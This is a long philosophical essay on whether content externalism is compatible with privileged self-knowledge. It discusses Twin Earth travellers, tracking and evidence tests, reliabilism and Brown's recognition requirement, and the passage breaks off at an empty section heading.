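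Some critics think that Burge makes self-knowledge too easy to be worth having. Boghossian notes that to know a fact that could have been otherwise, people normally have to observe it or infer it from something they have observed. He calls such knowledge a cognitive achievement. Sally seems to achieve very little, since she would have been right whatever she had been thinking. Mulnix objects that Burge's account is both too strong, because it leaves no room for error, and too weak, because it ensures only that the contents match. She quotes Michael McKinsey's remark that, even if they match, the person might not know that what she was having was a thought, "as opposed to being, say, an episode of indigestion".

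The complaint about error is easier to answer. Boghossian argues that self-knowledge must be an achievement because people are sometimes wrong about their own minds and often fail to notice what is in them. But as Kraay replies, Boghossian himself showed how few judgements are self-verifying. Burge can say that all judgements except these few can be false. McKinsey's point about indigestion is also irrelevant here, because the discrimination argument assumes that Sally knows she is thinking *something*, and its conclusion is only that she does not know what.

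The worry about achievement is more serious. A compatibilist can reply that armchair knowledge of one's own thoughts ought to be easy to get. People have to work to find out whether they are looking at a barn because barns exist independently of their judgements, so the judgements may not match the facts. When Sally judges what she is thinking, her thought is part of her judgement, so the two cannot fail to match. Asking her to investigate as well would mean requiring self-knowledge to resemble perception, and Burge rejects that requirement.

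This explains why Sally's judgement is true, but it does not fully explain why she is entitled to make it. A photocopier can also produce something accurate without knowing anything. In 1996 Burge added an argument for the entitlement. Someone who reasons critically has to check whether her reasons support her beliefs, and she could not do this unless she was entitled to her judgements about what those reasons and beliefs were. Burge concludes that people have this entitlement, since they do reason critically. Unlike his original point, this argument applies to beliefs and intentions as well as to passing thoughts.

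However, if Sally's entitlement comes from the needs of critical reasoning, it is harder to claim that people can do without comparative knowledge. To check an argument, a person has to know whether a word means the same thing each time it appears. In an example of Ludlow's that Kraay reports, a traveller on Twin Earth reasons, "I am thinking that water is wet, and I thought that water is wet before, so I have thought that water is wet at least twice." If her present thought is about twater and her earlier one was about water, her conclusion does not follow, and she cannot discover this by reflection alone.

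Kraay replies that ordinary reasoners face the same danger. Someone who sees Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning may conclude that she has seen two stars, and she cannot discover by reflection that she has seen one planet twice. Burge holds that the traveller in Ludlow's example has made a blameless mistake of memory, not of reasoning. That may excuse her, but it does not give her the ability to check her own arguments, and that ability was the reason for thinking she was entitled to her judgements.

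## The man who reads entrails to learn whether he has a brain

Falvey and Owens defend Sally's self-knowledge by pointing out that if she had been thinking about twater, she would not have believed she was thinking about water. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye object that a belief can meet this condition without being knowledge. In *Is Content-Externalism Compatible with Privileged Access?* (1998), they describe a man who could not falsely believe that he has a brain, because without one he would believe nothing, but who does not know that he has one.

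Stubbs calls this man Dennis the Diviner. Dennis has heard a rumour that an evil wizard is turning people's brains into sawdust, and he worries that he is a victim. He reads a chicken's entrails and, by coincidence, concludes from them, correctly, that he has a brain. We have to suppose that his belief rests only on the entrails, since he could have reassured himself by noticing that he was worrying. On that supposition, hardly anyone would say he knows that he has a brain.

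The evidence test also implies that Dennis does not know he has a brain. The entrails would have looked the same if his head had been full of sawdust, so his evidence is compatible with the alternative he fears. The tracking test does not give this result. With a head full of sawdust, Dennis would have had no beliefs, and so would not have believed that he had a brain. He therefore passes the test, but it specifies only when a person *lacks* knowledge, so it does not settle whether he knows. McLaughlin and Tye take this as a reason to keep the evidence test.

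Falvey and Owens can still agree that Dennis does not know. The evidence test also counts against Dennis only if sawdust is a relevant alternative. Stubbs says it is, however unlikely, because of the question Dennis is asking. But if asking about sawdust makes it relevant, then a person who has never left Earth presumably makes twater relevant by asking whether she is thinking about it. So a compatibilist who uses Dennis to defend the evidence test will find it harder to use Warfield's reply as well.

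A fuller version of the tracking idea rules out knowledge in Dennis's case, but not in a variant of it. On this version, which *Reliabilism and Privileged Access* (Michaelian 2009) takes from Nozick, a person tracks a truth if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Dennis fails the first condition, because he might easily have read another chicken's entrails as meaning that he had no brain. But suppose that he takes every pattern of entrails to mean that he has a brain. He would then believe it whenever he had a brain and consulted a chicken, and never when he had none. He would track the truth perfectly but still not know that he has a brain.

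### Beliefs that cannot be false

The lucky guess that 1,009 is prime raises a similar problem. The number could not have failed to be prime, so we cannot sensibly ask what the guesser would have believed if it had not been. The tracking test therefore does not count against the guess. The evidence test does not count against it either, because a relevant alternative has to be possible. The guess gives McLaughlin and Tye no reason to prefer their test.

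In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argues that a belief can be guaranteed to be true without being justified. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. Since mathematics is a special case, Goldman adds an example of a belief that could have been false if nobody had held it. Humperdink has been taking logic lessons from Elmer Fraud, who tells him that any statement of the form "A or B or C…" with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink meets such a statement and believes it because of Fraud's rule. Its seventh part is "I exist", so anyone who believes the statement is right, but Humperdink does not notice this.

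Goldman says we have to look at what causes a belief. Humperdink's belief comes from a bogus rule, and Dennis's comes from reading a chicken's entrails. The same point applies to Burge's self-verifying judgements, so a compatibilist also needs to show that Sally came to make hers in a good way.

One might instead require a person to recognise that her belief guarantees its own truth, much as Parent and Goldberg suggest. Humperdink would fail this requirement. Goldman could not adopt it, because he wanted to explain justification without using terms that already imply knowledge, such as "recognise". A compatibilist without that aim can adopt it, but then has to deny knowledge to people who have never thought about why their judgements are true.

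### Four claims that cannot all be true

McLaughlin and Tye present the discrimination argument as a conflict between four claims:

1. The evidence test is correct.
2. When people know by introspection what they are thinking, their knowledge rests on evidence that they can introspect.
3. People can know from the armchair what they are thinking.
4. For at least one kind of thought, a person could be thinking it, with her introspection working properly, while the evidence she can introspect is compatible with her thinking some relevant alternative thought.

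Suppose Sally is the person described in the fourth claim. The second claim implies that any introspective knowledge she has of her thought must rest on her introspectible evidence. That evidence is compatible with her thinking about twater, so by the first claim she does not know that she is thinking about water. This contradicts the third claim, if that claim covers travellers as well as people who stay at home.

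McLaughlin and Tye reject the fourth claim. Externalists seem committed to it because they hold that a person's surroundings help determine what she thinks, while the evidence she can introspect seems to be the same whatever her surroundings. But externalism is a view about content and does not imply that the evidence is the same. An externalist could say that the evidence also depends on her surroundings.

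Their proposal is to identify Sally's evidence by what it causes her to believe, which gives her different evidence on each planet. Evidence that feels the same but has different effects is no more mysterious than two pills that look and taste alike when only one of them makes people sleepy.

But the proposal reintroduces the tracking test. Suppose that part of what makes something Sally's evidence is that it causes her to believe that she is thinking about water. Then she could have this evidence while thinking about twater only if it could still cause her to believe that she was thinking about water. The tracking test checks whether she would believe this. The two tests also give the same result for Henry, since the look of a façade would cause him to believe that there was a barn.

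If we describe Dennis's evidence in the same way, he passes the evidence test too. His evidence is now a reading that causes him to believe he has a brain, and no reading could cause him to believe this if his head were full of sawdust. So the change that lets Sally pass also makes the test give the wrong verdict on Dennis, and McLaughlin and Tye kept the test because it gave the right one.

McLaughlin and Tye could reply that the entrails have the same causal *powers* whether or not Dennis has a brain, just as a key keeps its power to turn a lock that someone has taken away. But an incompatibilist can say the same about Sally, because what goes on inside her is alike on both planets and leads to different beliefs only because her surroundings differ. If causal powers depend on surroundings, the entrails have different powers when Dennis has no brain, and if they don't, it is hard to see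 how Sally's two pieces of evidence differ. McLaughlin and Tye might insist that only introspective evidence depends on its effects, but they would need a reason for treating it differently from entrails.

Their solution shows that externalists can consistently reject the fourth claim. But it does little to explain how Sally knows what she is thinking, because it mostly redescribes the fact that her beliefs change along with her thoughts. Stubbs, too, thinks their reply differs only superficially from Falvey and Owens's. He objects that both replies rely on evidence that has a certain feel, because he thinks that thoughts have no feel.

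If Stubbs is right about that, it may be better to give up the second claim. Someone who knows what she is thinking may not rely on evidence. The evidence test concerns only beliefs based on evidence, so it would not apply to her, though it would still apply to Dennis, who does consult evidence. The compatibilist would then have to say what else makes an introspective belief knowledge. A reliabilist can answer that a reliable process produces it.

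### Larkin's inner sense

The philosopher William Larkin accepts that answer and thinks it is enough if the process happens to be reliable. Larkin's *Concepts and Introspection* describes introspection as an inner sense, a mechanism by which thoughts cause judgements about themselves. Nothing guarantees that a judgement will match the thought that caused it, but if the mechanism is reliable, the judgement is warranted. Since the mechanism is internal, a person doesn't have to investigate her surroundings or infer what she is thinking.

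Larkin distinguishes two ways of ruling out an alternative. A person can rule it out in the evidential sense if she has enough evidence to warrant believing it is false. She can rule it out in the tracking sense if she would believe it, instead of what she now believes, if it were true. Larkin rejects the demand that people rule out alternatives in the evidential sense, but he allows that a reliabilist may require them to do so in the tracking sense.

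This tracking sense is stricter than Falvey and Owens's test, which requires only that the person would no longer hold her original belief. If Dennis's head were full of sawdust, he would have no beliefs, so he would not believe that it was full of sawdust, and he therefore can't rule this out in Larkin's sense. But the same is true of a patient whose doctor has just shown her a scan of her own brain, and she surely knows that she has one. A better reason to deny that Dennis knows he has a brain, which Larkin's reliabilism already provides, is that reading entrails is not a reliable way to find things out.

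Sally would seem to do well by Larkin's standard, because on the usual account a twater thought would cause her to believe that she was thinking about twater. Larkin disagrees, and *Concepts and Introspection* describes a traveller named Bob who acquires a new concept after an unnoticed move. Larkin argues that Bob fails to realise that his concepts have changed because he systematically mistakes the new concept for the old one, and so does not know that he has it. If he could correctly report a thought that used the new concept, he would know that he had it. Larkin therefore concludes that Bob's reports of such thoughts are false, even though there is nothing wrong with his introspection.

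Larkin supports this with the example of a teacher who has a student named Sherry. Halfway through the term, Sherry's twin, Terry, starts coming to class in her place, and the teacher doesn't notice. He sees Terry every week, but he never becomes aware that Terry is in his class.

The comparison with Bob is unconvincing. The teacher is wrong about who is in the room because he still uses "Sherry" as a name for the first twin. But Bob's word "water" has come to express his new concept, and he can use that concept to report his thought just as he uses it to think about the local liquid. He may wrongly believe that he has had the concept all his life, but that mistake is about his past. A merely causal link between thought and report allows the error Larkin describes but gives us no reason to expect it.

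If Larkin is right about Bob, Sally fails the tracking test, because she would have reported a twater thought as a water thought. Larkin's reliabilism therefore loses much of what Falvey and Owens were defending. He thinks the loss is mild, since everyone can still know what they are thinking except people whose concepts have changed without their noticing.

Some philosophers will object that this makes introspection no better than eyesight. Larkin, in *A Broad Perceptual Model of Privileged Introspective Judgments*, replies that introspective judgements have an advantage even if they can be false. Suppose Sam judges that he is thinking that the Orioles last won the World Series in 1970, but a highly reliable brain scanner prints out that he is thinking they last won it in 1983. Larkin argues that to be aware of this counter-evidence and reason from it, Sam has to trust the introspective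 faculty that the evidence is supposed to discredit, so it can never be irrational for him to stick to his judgement. By contrast, a woman who trusts her eyes after a reliable source has told her they are faulty is irrational.

This argument seems too strong. Sam can read the printout and believe it without first introspecting that he believes it. Even if he does use introspection, people can reasonably use a faculty to discover its own faults, as when someone adds a column of figures twice, gets different totals and concludes that her arithmetic is unreliable today.

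### How much a reliable process provides

Michaelian judges the traveller more favourably. He relies on the principle, close to Gibbons's account, that when a person introspects, her thought reliably causes her to believe that she has a thought with that content. He concludes that introspection can rule out the twater thought, which amounts to rejecting premise 1. The traveller can do this without noticing a difference between the two thoughts, so an incompatibilist may complain that Michaelian uses "rule out" in a weak sense.

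Michaelian considers his principle uncontroversially true, but Bob would be a counterexample to it if Larkin were right about him. Both philosophers are reliabilists. They disagree about the traveller because they disagree about what his thoughts would cause him to believe.

Michaelian focuses on process reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if the process behind it tends to produce more true beliefs than false ones. He notes that a process reliabilist cannot infer that a belief is always justified from the fact that it is always true, without knowing how reliable the process is in general. By this standard, Dennis's belief is unjustified, assuming that entrails are a poor guide to most things. The guess about 1,009 also does badly. Only 1,061 of the 4,500 odd four-digit numbers are prime, so guessing that each one is prime would be right about 24 per cent of the time.

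Michaelian derives a modest form of privileged access from process reliabilism. When a person's introspection is working properly, her beliefs about the contents of her present thoughts are justified, and she can sometimes form such beliefs. These beliefs can still be false, and we might have lacked this kind of access. Having it also does not imply that she knows her thoughts better than anyone else could.

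Brie Gertler thinks that self-knowledge must have this further advantage. In her example, Nora, a future neuroscientist, connects herself and Nick to a machine that makes her believe that Nick is thinking about gin when, and only when, he is. Her belief is as reliable as Nick's own, so a reliabilist has to say that it is equally well justified. Gertler thinks this counts against a purely causal account of self-knowledge. Michaelian accepts the result and concludes that self-knowledge need not be better than every other way of knowing someone's thoughts. He imagines a world in which implanted machines have replaced everyone's introspection and do the same job. He thinks it would be strange to say that people there were worse off just because the machines were not introspection.

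A more serious threat comes from psychology. When people choose from a row of identical objects, they tend to prefer the one furthest to the right, but they cannot detect this by introspection. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their own behaviour by applying a theory, which is often wrong. Suppose a single mechanism produces 100 reports of what a person is thinking, all of them true, and 300 reports of why she did something, of which 90 are true. Only 190 of the 400 reports are true. A process reliabilist who judged the mechanism as a whole would have to say that even her true reports of what she was thinking were unjustified.

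How we classify processes determines which reports to count together. Following William Alston, Michaelian classifies them by the psychological mechanism that carries them out. He considers several theories of how people read minds, including their own, and the versions he finds most plausible all posit a special mechanism for detecting one's own current thoughts, separate from whatever produces the bad explanations. One of them, by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, posits a monitor that takes the belief that *p* as input and produces the belief "I believe that *p*". If there is such a mechanism, it can be reliable even if people explain their choices badly.

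Michaelian also considers a theory on which people work out their own thoughts the same way they work out other people's, from behaviour and background knowledge. He thinks this theory is unlikely to be correct. If it were correct, process reliabilism probably could not support even modest privileged access, and someone who had never left Earth would be no better off than the traveller.

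## The woman who imagines wasps, and reliability across similar cases

Michaelian assesses how reliable introspection is by grouping judgements according to the mechanism that produces them. Jessica Brown instead groups them by what they are about, and in her 2004 book on externalism and knowledge she uses this grouping to raise a problem for self-knowledge. She describes a woman whose judgement about her own thought could not have been false but may still not be knowledge, because the woman could easily have made a similar judgement that was false.

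Stubbs calls the woman Wasp-Phobic Wendy. She is so afraid of wasps that she often seems to hear one when none is there. This time the wasp is real, and she thinks "that wasp is near". She judges by reflection alone that she is thinking this.

The case relies on a form of externalism about particular objects, on which a thought about "that wasp" depends on the wasp itself. With a different wasp in the room, Wendy would have had a different thought, like the diner who sees a second sushi roll. With no wasp, she could not have had a thought of this sort, and philosophers disagree about what she would have been doing instead. She might have had a descriptive thought, such as that the wasp making that noise is near, which does not depend on any particular wasp. She might have been thinking about an imaginary wasp, an option Stubbs considers viable. The third possibility, which Brown's argument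 requires, is that she might have suffered what Gareth Evans and John McDowell called an illusion of thought, in which it seems to a person that she is thinking something when she is not.

### A hundred buzzes

Suppose Wendy seems to hear a wasp 100 times in a summer, and 30 of the wasps are imaginary. Each time, she tries to make two judgements about herself. The specific judgement is "I am thinking that that wasp is near." The general judgement is "I am having a genuine thought about a particular wasp."

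To make the specific judgement, Wendy has to think the thought it reports. She cannot do this when there is no wasp, so she makes the judgement only 70 times, and it is always true. The general judgement does not depend on any particular wasp, so she can make it all 100 times, and it is false 30 times.

| | Specific judgement | General judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Real wasp (70 occasions) | True 70 times | True 70 times |
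| Imaginary wasp (30 occasions) | Not made | False 30 times |

Wendy's method is therefore locally reliable for the specific judgement. To be globally reliable, it must also avoid producing similar judgements that are false. Brown argues that the general judgement is similar to the specific one because both concern what Wendy is currently thinking. If Brown is right, and if knowledge requires global reliability, Wendy does not know that she is thinking that that wasp is near.

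Wendy's case is a more serious challenge to Falvey and Owens than that of the man who reads entrails. Like him, she passes their tracking test, but she uses ordinary introspection, which is not a foolish method.

### Which judgements are similar?

Brown recognises that her argument needs an account of which judgements count as similar, and calls this the generality problem. The more judgements we count as similar, the harder it is for a method to count as reliable, since being liable to error in one of them is enough to make it unreliable. Adding thousands of correct reports about lunch and the weather would lower Wendy's error rate but would not make her reliable by this standard.

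Stubbs replies that Wendy's two judgements are of different kinds. In the specific one, she judges what the content of her thought is, while in the general one she judges only that she is having a genuine thought. If we compare the specific judgement only with others that ascribe a particular content, Wendy's method is globally reliable too, because she could not make any of those judgements falsely.

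This grouping is suspiciously convenient, since it includes only judgements that cannot be false. If we chose groups to get the verdicts we wanted, the requirement of global reliability would be empty. But Brown's grouping may be too broad. In the street survey by Colaço and colleagues, people readily agreed that a driver surrounded by fake houses knew he had seen a cow. They did not seem to think that being liable to mistake one kind of thing for another undermined everything he learned by looking.

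Grouping judgements by mechanism, as Michaelian does, gives Stubbs some support. If a monitor in Wendy's mind takes in thoughts and produces reports of them, it can produce her specific judgement. But on the 30 imaginary occasions it has no wasp thought to take in, so her general judgement must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the buzzing she seems to hear. Brown could reply that, as far as Wendy can tell, she does the same thing on all 100 occasions. It seems to her that she is thinking about a wasp, and she takes this at face value. Whether this counts as using the same method raises the generality problem again.

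Another argument against Wendy's knowledge does not depend on which judgements count as similar. If she knows by reflection alone that she is thinking "that wasp is near", and knows that she could not think this without a wasp, she can work out that there is a wasp. But it is hard to believe that someone who so often imagines wasps could discover in this way that one of them was real. So either she does not know what she is thinking or, as Dretske held, people cannot always know what follows from what they know.

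The choice of grouping also matters for Slow-Switching Sally. She has a genuine thought on both planets, so she does not make Wendy's mistake. But she also makes judgements such as "I am thinking the same thing as I was last year", and in the earlier example she was right about these only 52 per cent of the time. These judgements are also about what she is thinking, and if they count as similar to "I am thinking that water is wet", her method is not globally reliable either. Anyone who requires global reliability and wants to defend Sally's self-knowledge therefore needs to justify a narrow grouping like Stubbs's.

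### Whether a thought can be an illusion

In a review of Brown's book *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge*, Wikforss doubts that anyone can explain what an illusion of thought is. If there is no thought for Wendy to have when she only imagines a wasp, there is no belief about that thought either, so the illusion can't be a mistaken belief that she is thinking that that wasp is near. It must be a failure to think anything at all. Wikforss objects that this makes it hard to explain what people do. Wendy presumably ducks on all 100 occasions, and it would be strange if a thought explained this on only 70 of them.

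Someone who accepts illusions of thought could reply that Wendy has another thought every time, namely that there is a wasp nearby. This thought isn't about any particular wasp, so she can have it when there is none, and it is enough to make her duck. But then we no longer need the thought about "that wasp" to explain why she ducks when the wasp is real.

Even if such illusions are possible, they may not matter to most people. Brown thinks that Wendy is exceptional and that an illusion of thought is not normally a relevant alternative. Stubbs agrees, because Wendy must vividly experience hearing a wasp, not merely suspect that she has heard one. He concludes that she must suffer from some form of psychosis. This conclusion seems too strong, because plenty of healthy people have distinctly felt a phone vibrate in an empty pocket. They may sometimes be in Wendy's position when they think "that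 call can wait".

### Having to recognise water in order to think about it

Brown's own reply to the discrimination argument does not rely on reliability. According to Sawyer (2005), in *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge*, another review of the book, this is because Brown thinks the cases philosophers use to support reliabilism equally support the view that knowledge requires discrimination. She therefore gives a reply that someone who accepts premise 2 can use. Like Warfield, she argues that the alternatives are not normally relevant.

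According to Stubbs, Brown also has a deeper reason for thinking this about natural kinds such as water. To have a thought directly about water, a person must be able to recognise it. She must have come across it, be able to tell it from the other kinds of stuff around her, and know it is the same stuff when she meets it again. She can recognise water by its look and taste where there is no twater, but not where she might easily come across twater, so she cannot have the thought there. If this is right, nobody has a thought directly about water while a twater thought is a relevant alternative for her, and premise 1 is false.

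Brown cannot require this ability for every concept, because Burge's patient has thoughts about arthritis although he cannot tell it from other ailments. For concepts that depend on how a community uses a word, Brown argues that the troublesome cases do not normally arise. A person would have to move between two communities that define the word differently, be unaware of the difference, and still count as competent with the word in both. Brown thinks that if this were common, the communities would come to agree on one meaning.

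Stubbs replies that they may not have done so yet. In one of Ludlow's examples, "chicory" names different salad plants in Britain and America. Someone who splits his time between the two countries could fail to notice this for years, even if travel by people like him eventually erased the difference.

### Does Sally have any thoughts about water?

Brown's argument surprisingly implies that Sally cannot have thoughts directly about water, because twater is a live possibility for her and so she cannot recognise water. Stubbs considers what might be happening when she says "Water is wet".

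She might be suffering an illusion of thought. Her sentence would then be meaningless, which Stubbs calls bizarre. Sally can ask for water, complain that it is too cold and discuss its price with the neighbours, and she seems to make sense throughout. Wikforss makes a similar objection using jade. People have applied the word "jade" to more than one kind of stone, but it is implausible that learning this showed them they had never had any thoughts about jade.

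This reading also makes people's thoughts depend on remote events in a new way. If the secret agency that moves people to Twin Earth made twater relevant to Oscar, he would lose his thoughts themselves as well as his knowledge of what he was thinking, even if he had had those thoughts since childhood and nothing had changed in his head or in his glass.

Sally might instead have a descriptive thought, such as that the clear, odourless liquid she drank a lot of yesterday is wet. She would have this same thought on either planet, so she could know what she was thinking without having to tell it from a twater thought. But Oscar's word "water" would still refer to water directly, so their thoughts would differ in form only because someone had moved her between planets. Wikforss finds it mysterious that surroundings could change the form of a thought. The proposal would also mean that people could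 not tell by reflection whether a description was part of a concept or just a way of picking out what the concept applied to.

We might say instead that Sally obviously has thoughts about water. If having them requires being able to recognise water, she must be able to recognise it, and twater must somehow be irrelevant to her. Stubbs calls this argument "quasi-transcendental" because it starts from the fact that she has the thought and infers what must be true for her to have it. He notes that it may seem ad hoc. Sally spends years at a time drinking twater, and it is hard to imagine what would make twater a relevant possibility for her if that does not.

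The illusion reading also does little for Sally's self-knowledge. It removes the worry that she doesn't know *which* thought she is having, but only by implying that she isn't having one. She would still believe she was, like Wendy on an imaginary occasion. Brown can add that ordinary people are not in this position, because nobody is secretly moving them between planets. But that is Warfield's reply, and Stubbs asks why anyone who accepts it still needs the requirement about recognition.

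### The cat that ran away

Stubbs raises the further difficulty that a look-alike might stop someone from knowing what she is thinking even if it does not stop her from recognising a thing. He explains this using Brown's account, adapted from Evans, of thoughts about things that have gone out of sight. On this account, a person can go on thinking about a particular cat after it has run off only if she would recognise it as the same cat if she met it again. This requires that no look-alike could have reached the area where the first cat might now be.

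Nicola sees a cat called Tibby, which runs away. A minute later, Nicola is still thinking about Tibby. Suppose that no cat can cover more than 800 metres in a minute, and that an identical cat, Kitty, was two kilometres away when Tibby ran off. Tibby must be within 800 metres of where Nicola saw her, and Kitty could not have come closer than 1,200 metres to that spot. So Nicola would not mistake Kitty for Tibby if she met Tibby again now, and she satisfies Brown's condition for thinking about Tibby.

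But if the cats had swapped places that morning, Nicola would have seen Kitty and would now be thinking about Kitty instead. This could easily have happened, and she would not have noticed any difference. If thinking about Kitty is a relevant alternative, Nicola can think about Tibby without being able to tell that thought from the alternative, and Brown's strategy fails. Brown could argue that a look-alike that is irrelevant to recognising a cat is also irrelevant to knowing what one is thinking about. Stubbs finds it just as plausible that Nicola could not recognise Tibby, since she does not know what she is thinking, or that a look-alike can be relevant to knowing one's thought without being relevant to recognising the cat.

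Brown reaches a conclusion she calls "disappointing" about cases where the thinker can still see the object. Sandra sees a child in a playground and thinks "that child is happy". The child is Anja, but it could easily have been her identical twin, Tanja. Sandra does not need to recognise Anja to think about her, because she can see her. The requirement about recognition therefore does not help, and Brown concludes that Sandra does not know what she is thinking. A reliabilist can reply that she does, because if she had seen Tanja, she would have correctly reported a thought about Tanja.

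### Evans's requirement

Brown's view resembles a more general requirement that Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans began with Bertrand Russell's principle that people cannot make a judgement about something without knowing what the judgement is about. He took this to mean that the thinker must be able to distinguish the object from all other things. Sainsbury's *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (2025) explains that a thinker might do this by perceiving the object, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing a fact that is true only of it. A statue, for example, differs from everything else in being a statue that occupies a certain place at a certain time. Someone looking at it can think of it as "this", as long as she knows what it would be for "this" to be the statue in that place at that time.

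Sainsbury objects that the requirement is too demanding. Students who have never heard of David Hume can start thinking about him as soon as a lecturer says that he was an eighteenth-century philosopher, even if they cannot distinguish him from every other philosopher of the period. Evans allowed that people in this position could use the name to refer to Hume, but he had to say that some of them could not yet *think* about him. Sainsbury rejects this distinction because a student who intends to ask a question about Hume is already thinking about him.

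*Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* (2017) notes that Evans's view has few followers and that critics have repeatedly accused him of giving no argument for it. The paper suggests that these critics have misread him. On its interpretation, Evans wanted to ensure that thinkers had conceptual abilities complex enough for objective thought, and was not trying to explain what makes a thought refer to one object and not another.

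### Two identical flying objects

Even if Evans is right, his requirement may not help compatibilists. In *Self-knowledge, Discriminability, and Demonstrative Thoughts*, Huiyuhl Yi imagines watching a saucer-shaped aircraft and thinking "that moves fast". Then an identical craft replaces it without his noticing, and he has what seems to be the same thought again. Each time, he can distinguish the craft he is looking at from everything else by seeing where it is, so he meets Evans's requirement. But he has had two different thoughts, one about each craft, and he cannot tell them apart. So someone can pick out an object without being able to tell a thought about it from a near-identical one.

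Yi then considers how an incompatibilist might extend Evans's idea to thoughts about thoughts. Suppose Sally could not even think that she was thinking that water is wet unless she could tell this apart from relevant alternatives. Nobody can know that she is thinking something without thinking that she is. So without that ability, Sally could not know what she was thinking. This would give premise 2 the independent support it needs, at least for judgements about one's own thoughts.

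To refute this argument, Yi changes the story so that the thinker sees only the first craft, though he could easily have seen the second instead. He judges, "I am thinking that that moves fast." His judgement is about his thought of the first craft, because he is looking at that craft. If he had seen the second, he would have made a different judgement and could not have told the difference. So he makes the judgement without the ability that the argument says he needs. Yi's reply seems right, but it removes only one way of supporting premise 2. An incompatibilist can agree that the thinker makes the judgement and still deny that it is knowledge.

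Yi argues that it *is* knowledge, because he uses the word "that" in what he calls an indefinite way, without taking the craft to be anything in particular. Similarly, a shopper who thinks "that looks delicious" about a peach may take it only to be some peach or other. By contrast, a father at a race who shouts "That's my girl!" takes the winner to be his daughter, and he may be wrong about who she is. Yi cannot misidentify the craft like this. He thinks that if he also understands that his judgement therefore makes itself true, he is entitled to say that he knows what he is thinking.

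Yi defends this against an example of Sydney Shoemaker's, in which a salesman puts his hand on a necktie he cannot see and says "This one is red". The salesman means the tie he put on the shelf earlier, but he may be touching another. Yi replies that the salesman has two intentions, to refer to the tie he remembers and to refer to the tie under his hand. The salesman may fail in the first but not in the second, and only the second matters to Yi's argument.

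What the indefinite use contributes is less clear. The father's judgement "I am thinking that that girl has won" would also make itself true, even if the girl were not his daughter. But the indefinite use does remove the mistaken comparison that troubled Moya, whose traveller wrongly added that he had thought the same thing two years before. Someone who takes the craft to be nothing in particular has no such mistaken belief about it, so it is easier to accept that he knows what he is thinking.

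Yi extends his conclusion to Sally by supposing that she is an expert on Burge who knows that her judgements about her thoughts make themselves true. But Sally takes the liquid in her glass to be the stuff she has drunk all her life, so she does not use "water" in an indefinite sense. Her claim to knowledge therefore rests only on her awareness that her judgement makes itself true, as in Parent and Goldberg's suggestion, and the example of the flying objects adds little support.

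Yi assumes that the craft exists and sets hallucination aside, so his argument does not apply to Wendy. She too could understand that if she manages to judge that she is thinking "That wasp is near", her judgement is true. But she could not tell by reflection whether she had managed to make that judgement.

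## The traveller who is told about the moves

Suppose someone tells Slow-Switching Sally about the moves and their effect on her concept, and she has good reason to believe it. But her informant doesn't say which planet she is on now, and she can't tell from her surroundings. She then judges, "I am thinking that water is wet."

Her judgement is still true, because she thinks the thought in reporting it. But she now wonders which of two thoughts it is, and she can't find out by reflection. Before she knew about the moves, Falvey and Owens could say that she knew each thought and went wrong only in comparing them. This is harder to say about someone who reports her thought and then admits that she can't tell which of the two it is.

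### Two readings of one's own words

Sanford Goldberg argued in several short papers between 1997 and 2000 that a traveller in this position does not know what she is thinking. He started from Boghossian's argument from memory but thought it did not depend on memory, because an informed traveller can find two readings of the words she is using now.

His argument relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of knowing identification. If a person recognises more than one relevant interpretation of what she asserts or believes, and has no basis for choosing between them, then she does not know its content. Sally recognises that "water" in "water is wet" may refer to the liquid on the planet where she was born or to the liquid on the other planet. Both interpretations are relevant because she actually moves between the planets, and she cannot choose between them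 by reflection.

The principle is plausible in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman finds the note "Meet J. at the bank" in an old diary. She realises that she could have meant the river bank or the place where she kept her money. Nothing else in the diary helps, so she doesn't know what she was thinking when she wrote it.

Anthony Brueckner replied in 1999 that the traveller lacks only comparative knowledge of content, which many compatibilists had already given up. Goldberg answered that his principle covers only people who recognise the alternatives. Even someone who thinks we may ignore irrelevant alternatives has to admit that Sally can't ignore this one. Brueckner disputed this again in 2000.

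With Goldberg's condition, the principle doesn't imply that someone who has never left Earth, or even a traveller who knows nothing of the moves, is ignorant of her own thoughts. Goldberg accepted that his argument therefore does not show externalism and armchair self-knowledge to be incompatible in general. But the condition does less to answer Brueckner. To find out whether "water" now stands for the liquid she grew up with, Sally would have to know whether her present thought has the same content as her childhood thoughts. She already lacked this comparative knowledge before she was told about the moves, and the news only made her aware that she lacked it.

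The diary case also differs from Sally's because the woman may be wrong if she guesses that she was thinking about the river. Likewise, when Henry hears about the façades, he learns that he may be wrong about the barn, and he should stop calling it one. Sally should stop saying that she is thinking what she thought last year, but she has learned nothing to suggest that she may be wrong when she says "I am thinking that water is wet."

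### Whether she can state her doubt

Goldberg's principle applies only if Sally can recognise the two interpretations. The philosopher Gary Ebbs has argued that doubts about this kind of ability undermine themselves. He was responding to a sceptic who reasons like this. If I am on Earth, my sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet. If I am on Twin Earth, it expresses the thought that twater is wet. I can't know by reflection alone which thought it expresses. Ebbs objected that the sceptic uses "water" to state his first premise. If he doesn't know what thought he expresses with that word, he doesn't know what the premise says, so he can hardly be justified in accepting it.

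Brueckner, taking the sceptic's side, replied that the premise seems true whatever "water" means, since anyone can truly say that her sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet. Ebbs then imagined a speaker whose word "water" refers to H2O but whose word "Earth" refers to Twin Earth. If that speaker stated the premise, it would mean that on Twin Earth the sentence expresses a thought about H2O, which is false.

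Brueckner fell back on a dilemma. If the sentence expresses the thought the sceptic takes it to express, the sceptic's premise is true and his argument stands. If it doesn't, the sceptic is wrong about what he is thinking, so he still doesn't know his own thought. Ebbs still thought that the sceptic had given up his reason for doubt along with his premise, and the two continued the argument in a joint book in 2012.

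Sally can avoid most of this difficulty, because she can state her doubt without using the word "water". She can ask whether the word stands for the liquid on the planet where she was born or on the other one, and she would understand that question on either planet. Her doubt also rests on what someone has told her about her own life, not on a far-fetched possibility. The doubt makes sense, but it is about which liquid her word stands for, and she still has no reason to think that her judgement could be false.

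### Whether the news can defeat her judgement

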